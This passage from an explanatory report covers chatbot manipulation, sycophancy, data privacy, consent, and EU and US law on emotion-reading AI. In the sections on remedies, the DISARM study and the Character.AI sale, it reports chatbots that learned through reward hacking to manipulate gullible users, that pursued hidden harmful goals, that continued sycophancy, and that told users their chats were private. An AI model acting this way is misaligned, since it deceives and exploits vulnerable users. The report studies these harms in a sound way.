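The most direct remedy is to change what the model learns from. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer an optional mode trained on how people are doing days or weeks later, including whether they regret a decision or have made progress towards a goal. Users would choose whether the assistant acted as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to explain why it disagreed, and users could overrule it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) also warns that ratings given during a chat can mislead, because people may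 not know whether advice is good until they have followed it.

Both papers make a case for such training but don't show that it works, and it faces serious obstacles. If a man feels better after a month and 200 messages, the developer can't easily tell which replies helped. Han and colleagues predicted hearts well, but they warn that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, are much harder to model.

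The effects may also be tiny. If one version of a chatbot improved well-being by 0.05 standard deviations more than another, a simple trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial that size before a major release. Measuring users' later well-being is therefore more practical for testing a finished model than for rewarding individual replies.

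Asking people later whether they regret a choice doesn't prevent manipulation either, because a chatbot rewarded when they report no regrets could learn to convince them that they chose well. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer periods improve. A developer could check people's answers against what they did, such as whether they saw their friends, but that would mean watching them more closely.

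A more modest change is to limit the influence of user ratings. Han and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking when they gave users' hearts a weight of 0.1, though the chatbot still became less helpful. They suggest counting hearts only for replies that also score well on helpfulness, so that a pointless "Bye!" would not be rewarded.

### Testing whole conversations

Many safety tests use a single message, but Ifländer and colleagues point out that emotional harm can build up over a conversation in which no single reply looks wrong. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of simulated conversations of several turns. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 56% in the longer test.

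Anthropic also had its models take over conversations in which an earlier model had already been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course only 10% of the time, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. The company attributed this to a trade-off between warmth and pushing back, which it had trained Haiku to do more, though some users could find it excessive. Anthropic has since released newer models, but the test shows that a model can do well in conversations it starts and still continue the sycophancy in one it takes over.

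OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025. In automated grading, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult conversations on the subject, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared replies found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, a smaller improvement. The clinicians agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time, so the result of even a careful test depends on whose judgement the company uses.

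These tests mostly cover problems developers already know about. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that testers should also simulate the rare users whose ratings reward bad behaviour, because a model may behave badly only with them.

### Goodbyes, breaks and referrals

The easiest remedy is for the chatbot to reply neutrally when a user says goodbye. Flourish showed no manipulation in the farewell tests, so a companion app can avoid pressuring users to stay. Developers can check for this pressure before each release by sending the chatbot a few hundred scripted goodbyes. But a neutral goodbye doesn't reduce flattery earlier in the conversation.

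Break reminders interrupt long sessions. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025, but its announcement gave no figures on whether people took the breaks. Most participants in the month-long trials chatted for only a few minutes a day, so they would rarely have seen one. The reminders are aimed at heavy users, who may be the most practised at dismissing them. A company could test whether the reminders help by showing them to a randomly chosen half of its heavy users, then comparing the two halves' sleep, mood and time with friends.

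Developers also want chatbots to direct people towards human help. In its principles for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should give that support while caring about whether they also have people to turn to. OpenAI's optional alerts to a trusted contact go further, because they don't depend on the user contacting someone.

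The evidence on referrals is mostly about what the chatbot does. Slingshot AI's results for Ash, for example, show that it directed users in a possible crisis to help, but not how many of them sought it. Suggesting that a user call their sister helps only if they have one and she answers, so a good test would follow up with users and ask whether they reached anyone.

### Showing users what the system thinks of them

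Letting users see and correct a chatbot's mistakes about them should improve its advice. ChatGPT users can read and delete the memories it has saved about them. When the ring-based stress chatbot misinterpreted the traveller's low mood, the traveller could correct it because the interpretation appeared in the conversation. If the chatbot had saved the interpretation where the traveller couldn't see it, the mistake could have affected later advice.

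Letting users correct their profiles protects them less against exploitation than against errors, because the damaging information may be accurate. A lonely woman can delete a note that says she is lonely, but the chatbot may still infer it from her late-night messages. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model had also learned during training to target gullible users, and no user could edit that behavior. A profile page would have to show both the system's estimates and how it uses them, for example by disclosing that it offers subscriptions more often to people it classifies as lonely.

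### Exposing the tactics

Warnings can work when they are specific. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled suspect replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the goal it might serve.

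People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 in the harmful direction in the ordinary chat, but only 3.3 points with DISARM, or 78% less. DISARM users also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less. Their willingness to follow its advice fell less than their trust did, and they did not resist in about 40% of their messages.

This is a better result than in the investment experiment, where disclosing the bank's interest didn't weaken the chatbot's influence. A general disclosure leaves users to work out which advice is biased, whereas DISARM pointed out the manipulative words. But every chatbot in Smith and colleagues' study was manipulative, so the study didn't test whether people would also distrust an honest one that the software wrongly flagged.

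False alarms would be likely in practice. In the experiment, the labels were reliable because the chatbot had to record its tactic and goal before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that record. When the researchers tried to label replies from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance. An independent warning tool would have only the text. The company that runs the chatbot can inspect its instructions and rewards, but a company that profits from manipulation has little reason to display the warning.

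## Who gets the data, and can people consent?

A company can use an intimate message to its chatbot to train its next model or target advertising. The message can also become evidence in a lawsuit or pass to a new owner if the company is sold. People can meaningfully consent to some uses, such as saving a note for the next conversation. Their consent means much less when they can't foresee a use or can't realistically refuse it, and nobody asks for the consent of other people mentioned in the messages.

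### From the phone to the model

If a woman types "I've stopped taking my antidepressants and my husband doesn't know" to a chatbot, the message usually leaves her phone at once, because most chatbots run on a company's servers. According to *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision on the chatbot app Replika by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, the American company behind the app, Luka, told the authority that it keeps personal data in encrypted databases on Amazon's servers in the United States. Encryption protects the data from thieves, but Luka's software must be able to read a message to answer it.

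The message reveals one fact about her health and suggests others, such as a history of depression. A company can store what it infers from the message along with the message itself. Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged, and the scores are linked to their chats, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). OpenAI predicts which users are under 18 partly from the topics they discuss and the times they use ChatGPT.

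If memory is on, ChatGPT may also save a note about the antidepressants for later chats. Deleting the conversation doesn't delete the note, which she has to remove separately. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends Temporary Chat to people who want to talk without using or updating memory.

Employees or contractors may read the message too. Google has warned Gemini users that human reviewers see some conversations, and that it keeps those conversations for up to three years even if the user deletes them. OpenAI's reviewers read some of the chats that its software flags for self-harm.

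Companies also train new models on conversations. OpenAI has done so by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, though users can opt out. Anthropic's 2025 rules let Claude users choose whether the company may train on their chats. It keeps the chats for up to five years if they agree and normally for 30 days if they don't. Character.AI told a court that users in the UK and the EU can opt out of training, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

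Luka said it trained Replika's model on users' reactions, such as "love" or "offensive", together with snippets of the surrounding conversation. It removed names, addresses and other identifiers, shuffled the snippets, and said it therefore used no personal data. But a snippet can identify someone without naming them. For example, if a user mentions that her husband is the only vet on a small island, her neighbours could work out who she is.

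### Advertising

The best-documented misuse of such data involved BetterHelp, an online counselling company whose therapists are human. It asked new customers about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and promised to keep their answers private. In 2023 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused it of passing questionnaire information and email addresses to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. BetterHelp also told Facebook which customers had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's ads. The company gained tens of thousands of paying customers this way.

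BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for partial refunds. The final order bans it from sharing health data for advertising, and the company had to tell the recipients of users' data to delete it.

Chatbot companies can use conversations for advertising without giving them to advertisers. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's chats with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who talks about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show ads, but it made no such promise about recommended posts.

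OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had expanded to the UK, Japan and several other countries by August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI doesn't place ads beside conversations about health or mental health, so the woman shouldn't see one under her message. But the software has to infer which conversations are about health to follow this rule. It is also unclear from OpenAI's help page whether a past chat about depression can affect an ad shown later beside a recipe.

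| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can earlier chats affect ads? | Yes, if personalisation is on | Yes |
| Health conversations | No ads beside them | Not used to choose ads |
| Ways to avoid it | Turn off personalisation, pay, or accept fewer free messages | Don't use the chatbot |
| Europe | No personalised ads at first | UK and EU excluded at launch |

The last option for Meta comes from TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*, and its European exclusions come from Briefly's *Meta to begin using AI chats to personalize content and ads*.

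These policies can change quickly. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to OpenAI's advertising rules between March and August. Some health companies can now advertise, though not beside health conversations. Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers to reach particular ChatGPT users, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target them, and that advertisers can't see who matched.

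### Courts

A 1996 Supreme Court ruling normally prevents American federal courts from forcing licensed psychotherapists to reveal what a patient said, but it doesn't cover chatbots.

In 2025 a court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep all consumer ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted. The EFF, a digital rights group, called the order a dangerous precedent. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September, but the court also ordered it to give 20 million conversations to The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI objected that these were private.

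The argument failed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Sag, a legal scholar quoted there, said the publishers would analyse the chats, not make them public. He expects similar demands in lawsuits over psychological harm. OpenAI removes names and passwords before handing over conversations but leaves in health and financial details, MediaPost reported, so the sentence about antidepressants would stay in, without the woman's name.

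Any one conversation was unlikely to be sampled, since ChatGPT was handling more than a billion messages a day. But users could not have used any privacy setting to exclude a stored conversation.

### Buyers

Character.AI is selling its consumer platform, though as of 5 December 2026 the sale still needed a judge's approval. The company filed for bankruptcy in October. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app, brand and AI models, at just over $32 million. Users' accounts and chat histories will move to the buyer, except those of users under 18. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

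Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer, arguing that the bidder, Smirks and Pangs, plans to keep the app running. That matters to users who don't want to lose a companion. But the new owner will still hold their conversations, and the people who confided in Character.AI didn't choose that owner. Smirks and Pangs was a day old when Character.AI selected its opening bid. The judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

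Before the auction, 42 attorneys general objected that the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore Character.AI's privacy policy, resell the chats and refuse requests to delete data. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Leaving out the minors' accounts meets one of their demands, but the sale may still include accounts of children who gave a false age. The company says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards. Whether users can hold the buyer to that depends on the final contract and the court's order.

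Bankruptcy law restricts a sale of personal data only if the company's privacy policy prohibited the transfer on the day it filed for bankruptcy. Character.AI had told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but its policy also allowed transfers if the company was sold. It had updated the policy in July 2026, while looking for a buyer.

The US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "opaque". When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it told them that nothing was shared without explicit permission. The court later ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). The ombudsman can advise the judge but can't veto the sale.

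The same problem arose when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025. States argued that the company needed customers' explicit consent to transfer their DNA data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe's Proposed Bankruptcy Sale Prompts States' Challenge* (2025).

### What European law protects

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis, such as the user's consent or the need to fulfil a contract, for every use of personal data. Article 9 also prohibits companies from using sensitive data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. For a chatbot, the most likely exception is explicit consent.

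The rules also cover information that reveals health indirectly. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even if the customer might be buying it for someone else. In a 2023 case about Meta, it said that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The rules therefore apply to a company that infers depression from someone's sleep, even if its estimates are often wrong.

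Emotion is less clearly protected because it isn't on the list. "I feel low today" might describe a passing mood or a symptom, and the rules that apply may depend on how the company uses the sentence.

Luka made an argument to the Garante that would remove most of this protection. It said it collected no sensitive data, because users share such details spontaneously and this counts as explicit consent. But the woman who mentions her antidepressants is asking for a reply, and telling the company about them doesn't give it permission to use the information for anything else.

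The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, but didn't settle this question. *AI*, a summary by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, gives three reasons for the fine: until February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of data, its privacy policy was inadequate and it had no age checks. The fine wasn't based on Article 9, and the Garante left the legal basis for using data throughout the life of Replika's AI system to a separate investigation.

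Luka's fine may be overturned. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Garante's €15 million fine on OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged violations, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. Luka also told the Garante that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, so a similar argument may help it.

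According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI's EU privacy policy requires consent for ads based on past chats but relies on the company's "legitimate interest" for ads based on the current one. If the current chat reveals an illness, legitimate interest isn't enough under Article 9 of the GDPR. OpenAI therefore has a legal as well as an ethical reason to keep ads out of such conversations.

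### The gaps in American law

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Its main health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It usually doesn't cover what someone tells a companion app, even if they would tell a doctor the same thing.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its case against BetterHelp relied heavily on the company's broken promises. A company that discloses its data sharing in a long policy is harder to accuse of deception, even if few users read it.

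Some states have gone further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect more of this information than its service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Residents can sue over violations. Nevada has a similar law that only the state can enforce, and Connecticut added health data to its general privacy law.

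Even Washington's law makes an exception for a buyer who takes over a company's assets in bankruptcy and follows the law's requirements, so it would not require Character.AI to get each Washington user's signature before the sale.

### What valid consent requires

Consent has to be informed, but people can't know what a company will infer from their data. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook likes to predict traits such as sexual orientation and political views. Liking a page about curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, which nobody who clicked "like" could have guessed. A longer privacy policy wouldn't have helped, because the company may not know in advance what it will be able to infer.

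Consent also has to be **specific**. The woman might want the chatbot to remember her medication so that it can ask how she is next week, but not so that it can choose ads. A single button that accepts the whole policy can't record that difference. OpenAI offers separate switches for memory and ad personalisation.

Consent is free only if refusing is a realistic option. Someone who doesn't want ads in ChatGPT can pay or accept fewer messages. That limit is a nuisance for a person planning a holiday, but it could mean unread letters for a blind man who uses a chatbot to read his post. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice said that users must be able to refuse unnecessary uses of their data without losing the service, though the company may charge an appropriate fee if necessary. A fee that seems appropriate to most users may be too much for someone living on disability benefits.

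The person must also be capable of making the decision, and that capacity can change within days. A man with bipolar disorder may understand a privacy policy in March, then share everything with a stranger's app during a manic episode in April. In England, the Mental Capacity Act presumes that people have capacity and treats it as specific to each decision. His diagnosis alone shouldn't disqualify him, but a consent box he ticked in March is poor evidence of what he wants in April.

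Children raise this problem on a larger scale. American law requires a parent's verified permission before a company collects personal data online from a child under 13. In the EU, the age at which children can consent for themselves ranges from 13 to 16, depending on the country. On 13 October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action, *Doe v. OpenAI*, over the company's acquisition of children's data. The next day, eight states brought suits that also accuse OpenAI of using such data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). No court has ruled on these claims. Parental permission also has limits, since a 15-year-old may be writing to a chatbot about her parents.

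Finally, people have to be able to **withdraw consent**. A company can delete a chat, but it can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. The court order in the copyright case temporarily stopped OpenAI from deleting chats. BetterHelp had to ask other companies to erase the data it had shared, but that data had already helped to sell subscriptions.

The woman's husband has given no consent and may not know that the chatbot has information about his marriage. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's policy covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a person. Asking everyone a user mentions for consent would be impossible, and would reveal what the user had said. Companies can protect these people by not building profiles of them.

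### When the aid records every sentence

A 26-year-old woman who can't speak might type with her eyes on a communication aid that reads her sentences aloud. The aid logs each sentence and the time. Speech therapists have long used such logs to see which words a person needs, and software can use them to predict what the person will type next.

At 200 sentences a day, the log would grow by 73,000 sentences a year. It would include what she says to her boyfriend and her doctor, and perhaps a complaint about the carer who charges the device and knows the password. A speaking person would have to wear a microphone all day to produce a similar record.

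Her mother set up the device and accepted the terms, although the woman can decide for herself. She knows that the device learns her vocabulary, but not that slower typing might reveal that her condition is getting worse. If she refuses the terms, she loses the device she speaks with. If she turns off only the advanced predictions, she has to type many more letters, as the SpeakFaster simulations showed. Her speaking friends don't have to do extra work like this to protect their privacy.

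Most of the log's uses don't require a permanent record of everything she has said:

| Use | What it needs | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking a sentence | The sentence, briefly | Always available |
| Predicting her words | Frequent words and phrases, stored on the device | On, with a pause button |
| Review by her therapist | Word counts for an agreed period | She decides each time |
| Improving the product | Some example sentences | Off unless she selects them |
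| Advertising or sale | Nothing that helps her speak | Prohibited |

She needs to be able to press the pause button with her eyes, because if she has to ask her carer to press it, she can't use it when she wants to complain about the carer.

### Alternatives to the tick box

Processing data on the device removes several of these problems, because a company can't sell or surrender conversations it never receives. Apple's Personal Voice, for example, lets people who may lose their speech create a synthetic version of their voice on their own phone or computer. But the strongest language models are too large to run on a phone, so a user may have to choose between privacy and better answers. Local storage also doesn't protect a user from a partner or carer who can unlock the device.

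Another proposal is to ask users for separate consent to inferences. This makes little sense when the chatbot is only replying, since it can't respond sensibly to the message about antidepressants without recognising that it concerns health. It makes more sense when the company wants to save the inference or use it for something else. The chatbot could ask, "Shall I remember that you've stopped your medication, so I can check in next week?" She can answer that more easily than a question about "improving our services". But if the chatbot asked after every message, she would soon agree without reading.

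In supported decision-making, a trusted person explains the options and the user decides. This helps people whose capacity varies or who are wrongly assumed to lack it. Under the UN's disability convention, governments must give disabled people the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. The man with bipolar disorder could plan ahead while he is well, for example by asking the app to stop saving memories if his sister tells it that he is unwell. He should choose the supporter himself, because a relative or carer may be the person he most wants to keep his messages from.

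Outright limits on data use protect people even if they don't read the terms or can't refuse them. BetterHelp can't share health data for advertising, even if users agree to it. Washington's law also prohibits companies from using virtual boundaries around clinics to track visitors or send them ads. But a legislature has to decide in advance which uses are bad, and some people might welcome a use that it bans.

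Badly designed limits on data collection could harm disabled people in particular. Google's Project Euphonia, for example, needs recordings of atypical speech, so a ban on collecting disability data would have prevented it. Even a demanding consent procedure could lead developers to leave out people with learning disabilities because explaining the project to them takes longer, and the software would then work worse for them.

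This objection is strong against limits on collecting data but much weaker against limits on using it. The man with cerebral palsy loses nothing if the law stops the company from selling his recordings to an insurer. Advertising is a harder case, because it helps pay for free services that disabled people on low incomes may rely on. But ChatGPT already carries ads without placing them beside health conversations, so a legal ban on placing them there should do those users little harm.

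## What does the law forbid and require?

The European Union bans AI systems that manipulate people into serious harm, and systems that read the emotions of workers and students from their faces or voices. Most other rules in Europe and the United States require companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI or to have a plan for users in crisis. Few of these rules would stop a chatbot from working out that a user is sad and selling her something. Families and state governments have sued over deaths and other harms that they blame on chatbots.

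### Manipulation that causes serious harm

The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world if they offer AI systems in the EU. Article 5 lists the banned practices, starting with harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break this ban into four conditions, and a system is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, brings it into service or uses it.
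2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, as the chatbot did in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the developer took suitable precautions. It covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a company couldn't defend a companion that "grabs" a user's arm just by pointing out that the pressure was obvious. Here the Act is broader than the definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

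The fourth condition, significant harm, excludes much of the manipulation that researchers have measured. The Act doesn't define significant harm, but the Commission suggests considering how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, whether small effects add up, and how vulnerable the people are. A chatbot that encourages suicide clearly meets the condition. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like use might also meet it. A companion app that uses emotional cues to keep people engaged remains legal if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

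Many real apps probably fall between those two examples. In the farewell experiments, the most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds, which is hardly significant harm. A regulator could argue that using the same trick every night for a year fosters dependence, and the Commission accepts that psychological harm can accumulate. But the regulator would need evidence linking the trick to the dependence, which the existing experiments don't provide.

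A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator has to show significant harm, but not that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the Act treats these groups as less able to protect themselves. The European Commission's examples include a therapy chatbot that influences people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products, and a system that simulates emotion in ways that foster unhealthy attachment in children.

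Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this second ban, because anyone can be lonely. The woman who gets a subscription offer at midnight would have to rely on the first ban, unless the app also exploited her age, disability or poverty. The fine for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Emotions at work and in school

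The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Employees and students are in a weak position to refuse, and legislators doubted the technology's reliability. The ban also covers job applicants and people on probation. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger, but may not track its staff's emotions.

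The European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and general monitoring of well-being doesn't qualify. An employer therefore can't scan its staff for burnout or depression, even if it wants to help them. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. If someone works with dangerous chemicals, the employer may monitor whether stress is making an accident likely, but can't use the results to assess performance.

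Emotion recognition that helps an autistic student or employee falls within the medical exception. A successor to Superpower Glass could therefore be legal in a classroom, although it would also read the faces of classmates who had not asked for it.

### Why typed words fall outside the definition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Faces, voices, heartbeats and ways of walking can supply it, and so can the rhythm of someone's typing, because it is a characteristic way of moving. The meaning of the typed words is not biometric data, and the Commission gives the analysis of written text as an example of what the ban does not cover.

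It is open to argument whether the workplace and education ban applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data. The ban's text doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission reads that requirement into it to keep it consistent with the rest of the Act. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree. On the Commission's reading, an employer would break the ban by scanning faces in a video call for sadness, but not by scanning the typed chat from the same meeting.

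This distinction doesn't match how accurately each kind of data reveals emotion. In El-Tawil and colleagues' tests on unscripted speech, words showed whether people felt good or bad more accurately than voice did. A better argument for the distinction is that people choose what they type but can't easily control their pulse or expression.

### What applies in December 2026

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but "high-risk". Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results. AI companions that use only text aren't specifically high-risk, but one that inferred emotions from voice or video calls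 could be.

Software that detects early signs of disease from the way people walk is also high-risk under the draft. The same reasoning seems to cover software that infers Parkinson's disease from typing rhythm.

Companies don't have to meet these duties yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them, as the law firm Goodwin explains in its briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. The bans were already in force, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the newest dates in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

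| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, exploitation, and emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to disclose chatbots and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Two new bans, on AI-made child abuse material and intimate images made without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, including those for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
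| High-risk duties for AI in products with their own EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The disclosure duties are therefore the main new protection for now. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), chatbot developers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. Both notices must come no later than first contact and be accessible to disabled people.

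A badge beside the typing box or a spoken statement would be enough to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions would not. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Under this rule, the organisation has to tell people about emotion recognition but doesn't need their consent. Telling them doesn't legalise a use that another rule bans.

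### Three cases

| System | Emotion recognition under the Act? | Banned? | Notice required now |
|---|---|---|---|
| School webcam that detects bored pupils | Yes | Yes | A notice wouldn't make it legal |
| Chatbot that infers sadness from typed text and offers a discount | No | Only if it is manipulative or exploitative and significant harm is likely | That it is AI, unless obvious |
| Car that detects drowsiness | No | No | None for emotion recognition |

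The European Commission lists inferring students' interest and attention among the banned uses, so using a webcam to do this is clearly banned. The only exceptions are for medical or safety reasons, so neither the aim of improving lessons nor parental consent makes it legal. A school may track pupils' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are reading notes, provided the software doesn't also estimate their anxiety. A pupil may choose to use a language app at home that reads his emotions, but his school can't require it.

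The chatbot is a harder case. The Commission's example of manipulation is a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. But a discount on a cheap subscription is unlikely to cause significant harm. Repeatedly selling useless remedies to someone with severe depression could cause such harm. If the depression counts as a disability, the ban on exploitation might apply too.

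EU consumer law may protect the sad customer better. It does not require significant harm, and a regulator needs to show only that an unfair practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Data protection law also limits what the company can do with her messages.

Drowsiness is a physical state under the Act, like pain, so detecting it isn't emotion recognition. EU vehicle rules require drowsiness warnings in new cars. If a drowsiness camera also estimated anger, that use would be high-risk in a private car and banned in a company lorry unless the employer could show that it was strictly necessary for safety.

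### Companion chatbots in American states

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is AI. The operator must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, the operator must report each year how many referrals it has made.

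When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep it from producing sexually explicit images for them. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law took effect two months earlier, in November 2025, and its definition is more specific. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that asks how a student's exam went could come close to meeting all three conditions. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and remind users of any age that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation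 and every three hours. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Connecticut's SB 5 also deals with companion chatbots, so a company operating nationally has several sets of rules to follow.

The break reminders required every three hours will mostly reach heavy users, as ChatGPT's do. Someone who has talked to an AI companion for three hours probably knows that it is software but may still be attached to it.

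Neither California nor New York bans the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested. An early version of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that clause. The final law is much clearer about what a company must do when a user mentions suicide than about which methods it may use to keep other users talking.

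### Therapy and medical devices

Illinois has taken the strictest approach to AI therapy. Under a law that took effect in August 2025, only licensed professionals may offer therapy. They may use AI for paperwork and, with the patient's consent, for some other support, but they can't let it hold therapeutic conversations with patients, make treatment decisions, or detect emotions or mental states. Unlike the EU's definition of emotion recognition, the ban on detection isn't limited to biometric data, so it could cover software that infers a patient's mood from written messages. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

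Utah allows mental health chatbots, but companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI and generally can't sell or share users' health information or what they type. Companies also can't use a person's messages to decide which products to advertise to them, though they may use the messages to decide whether to show an ad for the chatbot itself. That exception might cover the midnight subscription offer, even if the app made it because the user sounded lonely.

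| | Illinois | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| May a chatbot provide therapy on its own? | No | Yes, with conditions |
| Advertising based on messages | Not the law's focus | Mostly banned, except for the chatbot itself |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10,000 | $2,500 in an administrative fine |

The Illinois law could remove the better-tested products while leaving the less-tested ones available. Offering Therabot as therapy in Illinois would probably be illegal, even with clinicians monitoring it, because it talks directly to patients. ChatGPT can still discuss a user's depression as long as OpenAI doesn't present it as therapy. Slingshot AI responded to the law by turning away Illinois users who tried to download Ash.

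The FDA's rules also depend heavily on what a company claims. Software intended to diagnose or treat depression is a medical device, and the company may have to show the FDA that the software is safe and effective. An app that promises relaxation or help with everyday stress can usually skip this review because it counts as a low-risk wellness product. Two companies could therefore offer nearly identical chatbots and face different rules because one mentions depression in its advertising.

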